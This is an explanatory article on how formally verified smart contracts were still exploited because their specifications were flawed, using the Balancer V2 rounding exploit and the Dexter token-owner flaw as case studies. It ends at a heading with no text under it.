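# Formally verified smart contracts exploited through flawed specifications

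## What a proof about a smart contract says

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It has code (its functions), data (its state) and an address, and it can hold money. Nick Szabo, who coined the term, likened it to a vending machine, which dispenses a snack when someone inserts the right coins and presses the right button, with no shopkeeper present. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a primer on the Ethereum blockchain's website, explains that a deployed contract runs as programmed and that nobody can reverse a transaction with it, which makes errors expensive. Contracts can also call one another, so one team's program often depends on another team's code.

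A token is an asset that exists as entries in such a contract. According to *ERC20 Example*, by the verification software company Certora, a token contract holds a table of users and their balances and records the total supply. Its main operations are transfer, mint (create new tokens), burn (destroy them) and approve (let someone else spend the holder's tokens). Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is lending, trading and other financial business that Fortune describes as relying entirely on automated smart contracts. These contracts held $83.95 billion on 30 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026).

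Much of the trading goes through automated market makers. An automated market maker is a contract that holds two or more assets and sets their exchange price by formula, so a trader deals with a pool of assets and needs no counterparty. The owners of the assets, who deposited them earlier, earn a fee on each trade. The commonest formula keeps the product of the two reserves constant:

x · y = k

For example, a pool with 10 ether (Ethereum's own currency) and 1,000 tokens has k = 10,000. If a trader pays in 250 tokens, the pool has 1,250 tokens and must hold 10,000 / 1,250 = 8 ether to keep the product at 10,000, so it pays out 2 ether. One ether was priced at 100 tokens before the trade. The trader paid 125 tokens for each, and the price is now about 156. Large trades move the price against the person making them, which keeps the pool from being emptied.

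Real pools charge a fee. *A Formal Approach to AMM Fee Mechanisms with Lean 4*, by Dessalvi, Bartoletti and Lluch-Lafuente, gives the general formula. A trader who pays in an amount a, against reserves r₀ of the asset paid in and r₁ of the asset paid out, receives φ·a·r₁ / (r₀ + φ·a), where φ is the share of the payment that counts after the fee. With φ = 1 this gives the 2 ether above. With φ = 0.997, which corresponds to the 0.3% fee on version 2 of the exchange Uniswap, the trader gets about 1.995 ether. The other 0.005 or so stays in the pool, where it belongs to the depositors and raises the product to roughly 10,006.

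### Properties, invariants and induction

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that code satisfies a specification under stated assumptions. The specification is a written set of properties describing what the contract must and must not do. One can prove each property or refute it with a counterexample, a concrete state and input for which the property fails.

Properties differ widely in what they guarantee. The trading formula above could serve as a functional specification, which would fix the output for each input but not establish whether the result is safe for anybody. *Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols*, a set of conference slides by Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues from Certora, proposes economic properties for the same kind of pool. Nobody should get tokens out of a swap without putting some in, and nobody should profit by swapping tokens and immediately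 swapping them back. A contract could match its formula exactly and still violate one of these properties if the formula or the order of operations was badly chosen.

Many of the most useful properties are invariants, which must hold before and after every operation. For a token contract, one invariant is that the balances add up to the total supply. The contract can reach too many states to check one by one, so provers use induction. Certora's *Invariants* describes two checks. The base case runs the constructor, the code that sets up a new contract, and confirms that the invariant holds afterwards. The induction step starts from any state in which the invariant holds, runs any function that can change the state, with any input and any caller, and confirms that the invariant still holds. Every state the contract can reach comes from the constructor followed by some number of calls, so the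 two checks together prove that the invariant holds in all of them.

For the token this is short work. A transfer takes an amount from one balance and adds it to another; minting raises one balance and the total together; burning lowers both; approving touches neither. (Contracts that call out to other contracts in the middle of an operation need more care. Reentrancy, a call back into a contract before its earlier operation has finished, can catch the state half-updated, and Certora therefore offers a "strong" kind of invariant that the prover also checks just before such outside calls.)

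The induction step begins from *any* state that satisfies the invariant, including states the contract could never reach. Suppose the property is that no single balance exceeds the total supply. Correct code never violates it, but a prover may start from a state in which Alice and Bob each hold 20 while the recorded total is also 20, let Bob pay Alice his 20, and report that she now has 40. An engineer can remove this spurious counterexample by first proving the stronger invariant about the sum of the balances, which rules out the starting state, or by telling the prover to assume that such states do not arise. A proven invariant is safe to use, but with an unproven assumption Q, the step shows only that P(n) and Q together imply P(n+1), so the conclusion can be relied on only if Q is true.

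So every result of this sort has the same logical form: *given this model of the code and these assumptions, this property holds*. The model is a mathematical description of the program, which is what the prover works on. *A Survey of Smart Contract Formal Specification and Verification* (Tolmach, Li and colleagues, 2020) likewise defines formal verification as checking a model of the system against a specification. The result doesn't cover safety in general, or money, unless somebody wrote a property about it.

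### Alice pays herself

Sagiv and colleagues use a short transfer function to show how a good property can help. The function checks that the sender has enough tokens, calculates the new balances of the sender and recipient, and then stores both. Suppose Alice holds 20 tokens and sends 18 to herself. The function uses her original balance for both calculations, getting 20 − 18 = 2 for her as sender and 20 + 18 = 38 for her as recipient. It stores the 2 and then overwrites it with the 38, which gives Alice 18 newly created tokens. The corrected version updates the stored balance directly, first down to 2 and then back up to 20.

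The invariant about the sum exposes the error at once, because the balances have grown by 18 and the total supply has not. Other properties that a careful person might write do less well:

| Property of the transfer function | Correct code | Flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| The balances add up to the total supply | holds | fails |
| No balance exceeds the total supply | holds | fails |
| The recipient's balance rises by the amount sent | fails | holds |
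| If sender and recipient differ, one balance falls and the other rises by the amount | holds | holds |
| Everybody else's balance stays the same | holds | holds |
| A transfer fails if the sender has too little | holds | holds |
| The recorded total supply stays the same | holds | holds |

Certora teaches the properties about other people's balances and insufficient funds in two tutorial exercises, *Effect of transfer on the balances of various addresses* and *transfer under insufficient funds*. Both properties are worth proving. A specification made up of the last four rows would look fairly thorough, but the flawed code would pass it.

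The property in the third row, that a recipient's balance always rises, fails for correct code but holds for the flawed code, because correct code leaves Alice's balance at 20 when she pays herself. The first rule in Certora's ERC20 lesson requires the sender's balance to fall and the recipient's to rise, so the prover rejects correct code and gives a self-transfer as the counterexample. The lesson fixes the rule by restricting that requirement to transfers between different accounts and adding a clause that a self-transfer must leave the balance unchanged. The added clause catches the error, whereas the restriction alone would give the property in the fourth row, which the flawed code satisfies. A counterexample shows that the code and the property disagree, but a person who knows what the contract is for has to decide which is wrong.

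The security firm Trail of Bits gives the rule in the second row as an example in *The call for invariant-driven development* (2025). *Self transfer breaks invariant and accounting* (2025), a finding from a CodeHawks contest for beginners, shows a self-transfer error of this type breaking both that rule and the rule about the sum.

In September 2020 somebody used this error to take $8 million from bZx, a lending platform whose iToken contract had one line in the wrong place. The attacker returned the money within days, after getting caught, according to The Block's *DeFi protocol bZx attacked once again, lost $8 million*. *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework* (Milo, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) later rebuilt the contract to see which property would have exposed the flaw. A test that self-transfers leave a balance unchanged would have worked,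 but only somebody who already suspected self-transfers would write it. The paper instead tested that the sum of all balances stays the same across any call other than minting and burning, and the tool found a self-transfer that violated this property. This seems to me the best argument for testing economic properties rather than lists of special cases, because the person writing the property need not have imagined the attack.

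### Provers and auditors

Three kinds of tool produced the proofs in the best-known cases. Certora's prover is the most automatic. It converts the compiled contract and the specification into one large formula that describes a violation, meaning a starting state and an input that obey the code and the assumptions but break the property. Programs called SMT solvers then search for values that satisfy the formula's logical and arithmetic constraints. Any such values are a counterexample, and if the solvers establish that none exist, the property is proved. The solvers may also run out of time, and with market makers they often do, because multiplying and dividing unknown quantities is hard for them. For Uniswap, Sagiv and colleagues avoided this by replacing two price-conversion functions with stand-ins that are assumed to have only a couple of features, such as giving a larger output for a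 larger input. The prover then took 36 minutes to prove a rule that had previously timed out. This method is valid if the real functions have those features, which has to be checked separately.

The K framework starts from the language in which the contract runs. Engineers write formal rules for what each instruction does to the machine's state, and K uses these rules both to run programs and to prove things about them. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) notes that the approach can in principle serve any smart contract language. The rules for Ethereum are called KEVM. The proofs rely on symbolic execution. *Formal verification of smart contracts*, another page from Ethereum's website, explains this as running a function on a symbol such as "x, where x > 5" instead of a number, so that one run covers a range of inputs.

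In Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, a person supplies the argument and the software checks each step. This takes far more labour, but it lets one state almost any property. ConCert, the Coq framework that Milo and colleagues use, represents a contract as two mathematical functions. One sets up the initial state. The other takes the current state and an incoming message and returns a new state with a list of actions, such as payments or calls to other contracts. Chaining these steps gives a full history of the blockchain, so one can prove properties of long sequences of calls as well as single calls.

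All three leave a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to be true. For ConCert, this includes the tools that translate Coq into a contract language and the compilers that run after them. Compilers sometimes have bugs, as engineers from the company ConsenSys note in a 2025 post on the website of Dafny, a verification language. Certora's prover checks compiled code partly for this reason, and one of the company's engineers found a bug in the compiler for Solidity, Ethereum's main contract language, in the process.

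An audit is a time-limited review of code by experts, who may or may not use proofs. Auditors can notice a danger that nobody had written down as a property, which a prover will not do, but they cannot guarantee that they have checked every case. *Preventing an $8M attack on Ethereum's bZx deFI platform with property-based testing* (Milo, 2020) reports that two security firms spent 19 person-weeks on bZx and the misplaced line remained. A proof of the invariant about the sum would have had to cover the case where Alice pays herself, because it has to cover every case. But somebody would have had to ask for that invariant, and *Finding Bugs Automatically in Smart Contracts with Parameterized Invariants* (Bernardi, Dor and colleagues, 2020), a paper largely by Certora staff, found that stating the properties was the hardest part of the process.

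### Where a true proof can fail to protect

A smart contract's users can lose their money even when the proof about it is correct. The proof may omit a property, rely on a false assumption, use a simplified model, or leave out some of the code and settings.

*Formal verification in Solidity and Move* (Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini, 2025) describes a simple bank contract in which, as in the transfer example, a missing property can let an error through. One property states that after a deposit of n tokens, the customer's recorded credit rises by n. A second states that n tokens pass from the customer to the bank. Solidity keeps the record separate from the money, so a buggy contract can satisfy the first property while crediting customers for deposits the bank never received. A proof of the first property alone would be correct but would not rule out this bug. A missing property also let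 through the error behind the 2025 loss at the exchange Balancer V2.

False assumptions are harder to see, because they often look like common knowledge. Bernardi and colleagues checked 24 types of token for a limit on total supply, and found eight whose code enforced none. Six of the eight relied on something outside the blockchain to limit supply, in effect the issuer's restraint. All six would pass if the specification assumed that the issuer will not mint too much, but the holders would be no safer. A tool's defaults can also contain assumptions. In January 2026 Certora (2026) widened the range of starting conditions that its prover considers for other contracts, and warned users that specifications they had already verified might now produce counterexamples. In the extreme case, an assumption that nothing can satisfy makes every property provable, and the proofs are vacuous.

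A model always leaves something out. Dessalvi and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove, among many other results, that no swap can empty a constant-product pool. Their model uses real numbers, which divide exactly. Solidity has only whole numbers, so each division in a deployed pool may round, and a theorem about real numbers doesn't show who gains from the rounding. Dessalvi and colleagues are open about this simplification, which they chose because they wanted economic results that would be very hard to get from the code itself. The risk is that readers will mistake a theorem about the formula for a theorem about the program.

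The scope of a proof or audit is the exact code version, contracts and settings it covers. In a report on the code library OpenZeppelin, Certora listed the eight contracts it had proved correct against specifications that its own team wrote. Those proofs do not cover any other contract. Within a single contract, Certora's users can tell the prover to skip chosen functions, and calling a skipped function may break an invariant that was proved for all the others. When Runtime Verification, a firm that works with the K framework, audited the exchange Swaap, later code changes were out of scope, and the team lightly reviewed only a limited number of them. Settings such as a fee rate, or the list of tokens a pool accepts, can also change after the proof without any change to the code.

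## Choosing the properties to prove: Balancer V2

On 3 November 2025, attackers drained more than $100 million from Balancer, a decentralized exchange, across nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*. The money came from stable pools in the exchange's second version, V2. Certora had verified the pools' code in 2022, and nothing published since suggests that its proofs were wrong. They covered the number of pool tokens in existence but not the price of a trade, which the attackers exploited.

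A Balancer pool is an automated market maker with some additions. People who deposit assets receive pool tokens, each a share of everything in the pool, and hand them back when they withdraw. A stable pool holds assets that should trade close to one for one or at a known exchange rate, such as ether and a token that represents ether earning interest. Its formula keeps the price near that rate even for large trades. It does so with a number D, the pool's virtual total value, and BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) gives the approximate price of a share:

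price of a pool token ≈ D / total supply of pool tokens

(Engineers who build market makers call D itself "the invariant", which is a different use of the word.) The pools that lost the most were *composable* stable pools, in which people can also trade the pool's own tokens against its other assets.

### What Certora proved in 2022

The verification ran from June to September 2022. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) names three contracts in its scope and reports that the code was correct "with respect to the formal rules" that the Balancer and Certora teams had written. The prover found bugs along the way, and two researchers also reviewed the code by hand. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), which the company published three days after the loss, states what it had proved:

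- The sum of all users' pool-token balances never exceeds the total supply (the balance property).
- Nobody can mint new pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets (the minting property).

These are solvency properties, which concern whether a pool has the assets to back the claims on it. They are worth having, and the balance property, for example, would have caught Alice's payment to herself.

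But both properties can hold while the pool loses value. Suppose a pool has assets worth $1,000 and 100 pool tokens, so each token is worth $10. Because of a pricing error, a trader takes out $50 of one asset and pays only $40 of another. The pool now has $990, so each token is worth $9.90. The trade did not change anybody's pool token balance, so the balance property holds, and it created no new pool tokens, so the minting property holds too. The trader can repeat this, and the prover will report no violation of either property.

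It helps to write out what a depositor owns:

value of a deposit = (depositor's pool tokens / total supply) × value of the pool

The balance and minting properties prevent anyone from creating pool tokens or diluting other holders' shares for free. Neither property limits how much a trade can reduce the pool's value. Someone could have noticed this gap in 2022 without knowing anything about rounding.

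### Rounding in the wrong direction

Contracts on Ethereum count money in whole numbers of a very small unit, such as the wei, which is a billionth of a billionth of an ether. The usual rule is to round fractions of a unit in the pool's favour, so traders pay slightly more or receive slightly less than the exact amount.

In Balancer V2, a trader could specify the amount to receive and let the pool calculate the payment. The pool first converted all amounts to a common measure by multiplying them by a scaling factor, which in these pools included the exchange rate. As Certora explains, this conversion always rounded down, but it should have rounded up for an amount leaving the pool. The pool therefore calculated the payment for a slightly smaller withdrawal than the one it made. The code correctly rounded the final payment up, but the number it was rounding was already too low. BlockSec points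 out that the conversion back to ordinary units had two versions, one for each rounding direction, while the conversion into the common measure had only one.

The size of the error depends on the size of the trade. With an exchange rate of 1.05:

| Units requested | Exact converted amount | After rounding down | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.85 | 17 | 4.8% |
| 1,017 | 1,067.85 | 1,067 | 0.08% |
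| 17,000,017 | 17,850,017.85 | 17,850,017 | 0.000005% |

The pool loses 0.85 of a unit each time. If the unit is a wei, the loss is negligible, and an ordinary trade involves far more than 17 million wei. Reviewers understandably found the error hard to take seriously.

It mattered because a pool's reserves could become as small as the amounts in the top row. A missing unit barely changes D in a pool with many millions of units, but when only a few dozen units of an asset remain, it is several per cent of the reserve. D then falls noticeably, and the calculated price of a pool token falls with it. Anyone who can buy pool tokens at that price pays too little for their claim on the assets.

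Pools that held millions of dollars would not normally be so empty. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the audit firm OpenZeppelin, identify two design features that allowed it. Users could trade pool tokens within the pool, and the Vault, the contract that holds all the pools' assets, settled a trader's debts only at the end of a batch of trades. A pool could therefore be almost empty briefly during a transaction. Anyone who checked its reserves between transactions, or wrote tests using realistic reserves, would never have seen this state.

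### Two properties that would have failed

With hindsight, Certora names two further properties that would have caught the flaw.

Under the share-value property, no user operation may reduce the value of a pool token. A single trade can violate this property in the V2 code. The trader receives 17 units that count for 17.85, pays for 17, and lowers D. The supply of pool tokens stays the same, so D divided by the supply falls. A prover that could handle the arithmetic would have returned a nearly empty pool and a tiny trade as its counterexample.

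The round-trip property requires that a trader who swaps one token for another and then swaps back never ends up with more than at the start. In the flawed code, the pool undercharges for the outward trade, so the trader profits unless the return trade recovers the difference. It sometimes does, because the same conversion also rounds down the amount a trader pays in, which favours the pool. However, the prover checks all amounts and reserves, and one profitable combination is enough to violate the property.

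Trading fees can mask the flaw. A fee adds to the pool's value, and in a well-filled pool it is far larger than the rounding error of a fraction of a wei, so both properties would hold there even with the flaw. They fail only where the rounding error exceeds the fee. Assuming that a pool always has sensible reserves, a seemingly harmless way to remove spurious counterexamples, would therefore have excluded exactly the states in which this code fails.

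The properties also differ in how hard they are to state. The round-trip property only requires counting tokens without valuing them, but it misses a trader who buys assets too cheaply and never swaps back. The share-value property catches this, but it needs a definition of value. If the specification borrows the pool's own calculation of D, small approximation errors may make D drop by a unit even in correct code. The engineer then has to tolerate a drop of that size, which is about as large as the error the property needed to catch.

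### How simplified mathematics can hide an error

Certora also concludes from the case that abstracting the functions of StableMath simplified the proofs but can mask small rounding errors that compound. StableMath is the code library that calculates D and the payments, using a formula that combines the sum and the product of the pool's balances. Abstracting a function means replacing it with a stand-in, as Sagiv and colleagues did for Uniswap.

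Whether this is safe depends on the property. For the balance property, the stand-in can return any payment, because the amount a trader pays doesn't affect anyone's pool tokens. The proof is therefore valid, and it takes little computation.

The same stand-in is useless for the share-value property. The prover could set the payment to zero, find that the pool has lost value, and report a counterexample even though the code is correct. To prevent this, the engineer has to assume something about the payment. The obvious assumption is that the formula works as intended and the trader pays enough to keep D from falling, but that is most of what the property was meant to establish.

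Even with the stand-in, the prover might catch the rounding error, depending on where the stand-in begins. The faulty conversion took place just before the call to StableMath. If the stand-in is assumed to return a sufficient payment for the *rounded* amount, and the specification compares exact amounts, the prover can still find the difference between 17 and 17.85. It can't if the stand-in treats the whole trade as exact. Readers couldn't tell which of these happened from a report that included only the words "we abstracted the mathematics".

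Certora's list of the three contracts in scope does not include StableMath. Trail of Bits reviewed the composable stable pools in the same month, September 2022, and its report explicitly excluded the library from scope.

### What the reviewers knew

Balancer's developers knew about the rounding. In a comment next to the conversion, they wrote that amounts should in principle round in different directions, but that they expected the impact to be "minimal". In a longer version of the comment, they also wrote that there is no rounding error unless another contract overrides the function that supplies the scaling factor.

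That was true of the original code. According to Brener and colleagues, the scaling factor originally adjusted only for the number of decimal places each token uses, so it was a power of ten and multiplying by it lost nothing. From July 2021 Balancer added pool types that overrode the function to include an exchange rate. The predecessor of the composable stable pool followed on 20 September 2021. The exception in the comment now applied, but the conversion still rounded down. Developers can change code elsewhere without rechecking a comment. If they had written "this conversion loses nothing" as a property and rerun the prover on each new pool type, the prover would have found a counterexample in 2021.

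OpenZeppelin audited Balancer V2 twice that year. Brener and colleagues say the first audit, in February and March, covered the Vault and the original stable and weighted pools, and the second covered changes to the stable pool and StableMath. The second ended on 10 September, ten days before the composable pool's predecessor appeared, and neither audit covered a pool type with exchange rates in its scaling factor. OpenZeppelin has an interest in this account, but others can check it because it lists the exact code versions. OpenZeppelin's earlier audit of Balancer's first version had already reported that rounding did not always favour the pool. The auditors rated this as low severity but added that exploiting it might be profitable "under extreme conditions".

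Trail of Bits came closest. In April 2021 it found several similar rounding problems with a fuzzer, a program that tries large numbers of generated inputs, and wrote an appendix for Balancer on how to manage rounding. In October 2021 it reported a rounding problem in Balancer's linear pools, a related type. It could not establish whether the problem was exploitable in those pools, so it rated the severity "undetermined" and recommended testing the rounding direction of every arithmetic operation. The firm now says that attackers used this same vulnerability in 2025.

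There were later hints as well. Spearbit's (2024) audit of BEX, a copy of Balancer's code, listed at least two bugs from 2023 caused by incorrect rounding in this family of pools. Sagiv's slides for the 2024 FMCAD conference put DeFi's losses from rounding errors at $232 million. In April 2025, less than seven months before the attack, Certora warned that rounding mistakes as small as one wei had cost the industry over $100 million.

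Most of the relevant knowledge existed, but it was spread across several firms and four years. The people involved also had to judge severity by imagining how somebody might profit, and no one imagined a pool with a few dozen wei in it. Checking the share-value property with a prover would not have required anyone to think of that case, but somebody would have had to write the property and apply it to pools that had been running for years. Trail of Bits now recommends revisiting a project's tests after every new kind of attack.

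### How much was lost

Published figures for the loss range from about $113 million to $129 million. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) cited a same-day estimate of about $128 million from the security firm Cyvers. Balancer put the loss at $121.1 million in its post-mortem, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. Some of the difference comes from other projects that had copied the code and lost money in the same way. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* attributes about $113 million to Balancer and about $16 million to two copies, Beets and BEX.

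AMBCrypto reports that $45.7 million was "protected or recovered" and that attackers still controlled $75.4 million, which is the difference between $121.1 million and $45.7 million. But the $45.7 million includes $19.3 million that the attackers never had, because Balancer paused those pools in time. The subtraction is valid only if the $121.1 million also includes that $19.3 million.

Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, give a breakdown of the rescues:

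| Money | Amount | Taken by attackers first? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered by StakeWise, which issues some of the tokens involved | about $19.7 million | mostly yes |
| Returned by outside rescuers, some of whom got in ahead of the attackers | $3.9 million | partly |
| Moved to safety by Balancer and Certora from older pools | $4.1 million | no |

These add up to the about $28 million that The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* describes as salvaged. Subtracting only the top two rows from $121.1 million leaves the attackers with about $97 million. CertiK, which started from a higher total and also counted money returned to the copies, puts the remainder at $96.4 million. This seems a better estimate than $75.4 million, though it depends on what Balancer's total includes.

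### What changed in version 3

Balancer V3 was already running at the time of the attack and lost nothing. Certora checked that day that V3 did not have the flaw, and Trail of Bits confirmed this independently. V3's designers had simplified the arithmetic. Pools do all their calculations with 18 decimal places, the Vault handles the conversions, and every calculation has an explicit rounding direction. V3 also has no composable pools of the old kind.

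According to *Balancer V3* (2024), Certora verified the code in August and September 2024, while it was still changing. The verification included a round-trip rule, under which nobody can gain by swapping one token for another and back. Certora says the V3 Vault was too complex for the prover, so it proved the rule for a simplified pool and added tests where the prover could not finish a proof about the calculations. It says the rule does not exclude every exploit but makes this kind highly unlikely, because even in a simple model the prover considers every possible value, including minuscule reserves.

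That argument is reasonable, and the rule clearly improves on the properties of 2022. But a simplified pool has simplified arithmetic, and Certora itself learned from V2 that simplification can hide rounding errors. Confidence in the real pools' mathematics therefore depends partly on the tests and on people reading the code.

A rule about swaps also does not cover other ways to take funds. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) lists 21 issues from a six-week review, including three of high severity. Any of those three would have let somebody drain the Vault, and they involved permissions and bookkeeping rather than swap prices. Trail of Bits may have reviewed different versions of the code from those Certora verified, so these findings do not show that Certora's proofs missed anything they were supposed to cover.

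After the V2 loss, Balancer added limits on the states a V3 pool can reach. *How Balancer V3 turns a critical exploit into a new standard* (The Cryptonomist, 2026), a trade article written with the help of AI, reports that weighted pools now enforce minimum balances and that stable pools cap the ratio between their largest and smallest balances at 10,000 to 1. It also reports that Certora reassessed many of the V3 contracts and found no vulnerabilities. Such limits also help with proofs. An engineer who assumes that reserves never fall below some minimum risks missing bugs if the code lets them fall lower. Once the code rejects any operation that would take reserves below the minimum, the prover can check the assumption like any other invariant.

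Balancer also gave itself longer to react. The V2 Vault could be paused only during its first three months, a limit that Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* calls "hopelessly naive in retrospect". The V3 Vault can be paused throughout the version's maximum expected life.

### Totals, single steps and sequences

The properties of 2022 were about totals. Such properties are popular because they are easy to write and reuse. A tutorial by RareSkills shows how to prove one with Certora's prover. The engineer defines an extra variable for the sum of all balances, updates it whenever a balance changes, and uses the prover to check it against the total supply. This requires only addition and subtraction, not the price formula, so the same few lines work for both a simple token and a complicated pool.

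To check the share-value property, the prover must compare D before and after an operation, with all the multiplication and division involved. For a round trip, it must calculate two trades, the second starting from the state the first left, and longer sequences require even more calculation. The V3 proof suggests that this may be too much for a stable pool without simplification. However, Certora's *Guarding Growth* (2026) reports a proof that the value of a share never falls in version 4 of the lending platform Aave, and says that the company's 2025 work uncovered rounding errors that violated properties of this kind.

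Another, easier option is to specify the rounding direction of each step. For the faulty conversion in V2, the property would be that the converted amount leaving the pool is never less than its exact value. This property involves a single multiplication and doesn't involve D. The counterexample is 17 × 1.05. In 2021, Trail of Bits in effect recommended testing such properties, and Balancer wrote the rounding directions into the code in V3.

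Trail of Bits warns that checking each operation against the rule "rounding must favor the protocol" can miss problems that arise over several operations. The right direction to round an intermediate number is not always obvious, since rounding up a divisor makes the result smaller. Rounding that favors the protocol in one trade can also leave the pool in a state that favors the next trader.

A sensible specification for a pool like Balancer's would start with the share-value property, because that is what depositors care about, and add the solvency properties, which protect each depositor's fraction. Properties about the rounding in each step can provide much of the protection with little effort. If the prover cannot establish the share-value property for the real code, the property still belongs in the specification, marked as unproved. Had Balancer's specification done this, testers would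 have had a specific property to test, and anyone who read in 2022 that Balancer's contracts were correct with respect to their formal rules could have seen that the share-value property had not yet been proved.

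## Checking a specification against its purpose: Dexter

Balancer's 2022 specification lacked a property that depositors needed. The specification for Dexter, an exchange on the Tezos blockchain, described every operation in detail, but one of those operations was unsafe. The code matched the specification, so the proof succeeded despite the flaw.

Dexter was an automated market maker that traded tez, Tezos's own currency, for tokens. Its developer, camlCase, released it on 30 September 2020. Two weeks later, Nomadic Labs, a company that helps develop Tezos, presented a proof in Coq that the contract met its functional specification (*Dexter*, 2020). The proof supplemented an audit by Trail of Bits and extensive testing by camlCase.

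### What the proof established

Nomadic Labs wanted different people to specify, write and verify the contract. One specifier worked with camlCase on an English description of what Dexter should do, and then on a formal version in Coq. camlCase wrote the code, and two verifiers proved that it met the formal version. A verifier who finds that the code and specification disagree then has to ask the other two teams what they intended, rather than quietly changing one to suit the other. But time ran short, and the specifier helped with the proofs for 3 of the 11 operations.

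The specification took Nomadic Labs two person-weeks and the proof four. The result was 2,983 lines of Coq:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Importing the contract | 272 |
| Specification | 775 |
| Proofs of the main theorems | 919 |
| Supporting lemmas | 1,017 |

The verifiers used Mi-Cho-Coq, a Coq library that defines Michelson, the low-level language of Tezos contracts. The library translates a contract and its execution into a logical statement, which the verifiers could reason about without following each step of the machine.

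Dexter's functional specification defined, for each operation and input, what data the contract stores afterwards and what instructions it sends to other contracts. Under the specification, selling tokens for tez works roughly as follows. The caller names a number of tokens, their owner, a recipient for the tez, a minimum price and a deadline. If the deadline has passed or the price is below the minimum, the operation fails. Otherwise Dexter calculates the payment, updates its records and issues two instructions. One pays the recipient, and the other calls the token's own contract to move the tokens from the owner to Dexter. The theorem is that the code does this for every stored state and input.

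The verification work exposed several errors that the live version no longer contained. Some input checks appeared in the English description but not in the Coq version or the code, and others appeared only in the code. The code also asked for the seller's tokens before paying out the tez, whereas the specification put the payment first, so another contract that relied on the specification might have tried to spend tokens it no longer had. Contrary to the specification, some operations also accepted an order that arrived exactly on its deadline. Nomadic Labs did not think anyone could have exploited the last two errors, though it noted that the wrong sequence of transfers could have been dangerous.

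Each of these errors was a mismatch between two descriptions of the same contract. Separate teams are good at finding mismatches because each reads the other's work without knowing what the author meant to write. But comparing the English, the Coq and the code will not reveal a check that is missing from all three.

### Paying for tokens the exchange already had

In early 2021, Nomadic Labs was preparing an upgrade that would change the order in which Tezos runs calls between contracts. While reviewing contracts the change might affect, its engineers found an unrelated flaw in Dexter that let people withdraw money without authorization. Nomadic Labs' *Dexter Flaw Discovered; Funds are Safe* (2021), published on 20 February, says the company told camlCase privately and waited before going public. Rescuers then used the flaw to withdraw the money from the contract and returned it to its owners.

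The flaw arose because the operation for selling tokens accepted anybody as their owner, although sellers normally sell their own, as Nomadic Labs' *A technical description of the Dexter flaw* (2021) explains. The token's contract provided some protection because it moves tokens only if the contract requesting the transfer owns them or has an allowance from their owner. This still left two groups of tokens exposed: those Dexter owned and those whose owners had given it an allowance.

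Sellers usually gave Dexter a temporary allowance before a sale. If they didn't cancel what was left of it, a stranger could sell their tokens and collect the tez. Nomadic Labs found that several depositors had small allowances left over.

The more serious gap was that the owner could be Dexter itself. Dexter was always allowed to move its own tokens, so the token's contract accepted the transfer. A correct token contract leaves a holder's balance unchanged when the holder transfers tokens to itself, as with Alice's 20 tokens. Dexter therefore received nothing but still paid out tez as if it had bought the tokens.

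By the constant-product formula, a pool with X tez and T tokens pays this much, before fees, for a tokens:

X · a / (T + a)

Nobody can transfer more tokens than the owner has, so when Dexter is the owner, a is at most T. The payment is therefore at most X · T / (2T), or half of the tez. With a fee of 0.3%, the maximum is 49.9%.

Dexter kept its own count of its tokens and did not ask the token's contract each time. In a pool with 1,000 tez and 10,000 tokens, a sale of 10,000 tokens would have these effects:

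| | Tez held | Tokens recorded | Tokens held | Tez × tokens recorded | Tez × tokens held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| After an outsider sells their own tokens | 500 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| After a sale of Dexter's own tokens | 500 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 5 million |

The two sales look the same in Dexter's own records, which show the correct price and the correct product of 10 million after both. Only a comparison with the token's contract reveals that the product of the actual assets has halved. The two properties that Certora proved for Balancer would not have helped either, because the sale does not change anyone's shares.

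The code did what the specification said it should, as Nomadic Labs accepted.

### The limits listed in advance

Nomadic Labs had named three limits of its proof in October 2020.

- **Soundness of the specification.** Nobody had proved that the specification agreed with common-sense economic properties. The example given was that an attacker can't remove a depositor's funds without permission.
- **Calls between contracts.** Mi-Cho-Coq could follow one call to one contract and then stopped. It could show that Dexter asked for tokens, but not what the token's contract did in response.
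- **Behaviour over time.** The proof did not cover sequences of calls, so it could not show, for instance, that a depositor would always be able to withdraw later.

In February 2021 Nomadic Labs quoted its own warning about the first limit and called it prophetic. I think the second limit deserves as much attention. The company had illustrated it with the sale of tokens for tez, saying it would have liked to prove that Dexter really gets the tokens sold. That property was false, and the company had identified it four months before the disclosure but set it aside because the tool could not express it.

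Trying to prove the property on paper would not have required the tool. Anyone proving that Dexter receives the tokens has to identify the sender, and the proof fails if the sender is Dexter itself. This is easy to say in hindsight, but when a team lists a property that its prover can't handle, someone can still try to prove it by hand or look for a counterexample. The list in the October post would have been a good place to start. The third limit played no part in the flaw, because a single call was enough to trigger it.

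The auditors had looked closely at the same area. Trail of Bits' *Dexter* (2020) describes a four-week review of an earlier version in June 2020, which found 14 issues, five of high severity. One of the five was that selling tokens for tez sent the tokens to the user. Another was that an attacker could drain Dexter by abusing the operation that updates its token count. None of the 14 issue titles mentions the choice of owner, which may not have been in the reviewed version.

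### What the proofs of Dexter 2 added

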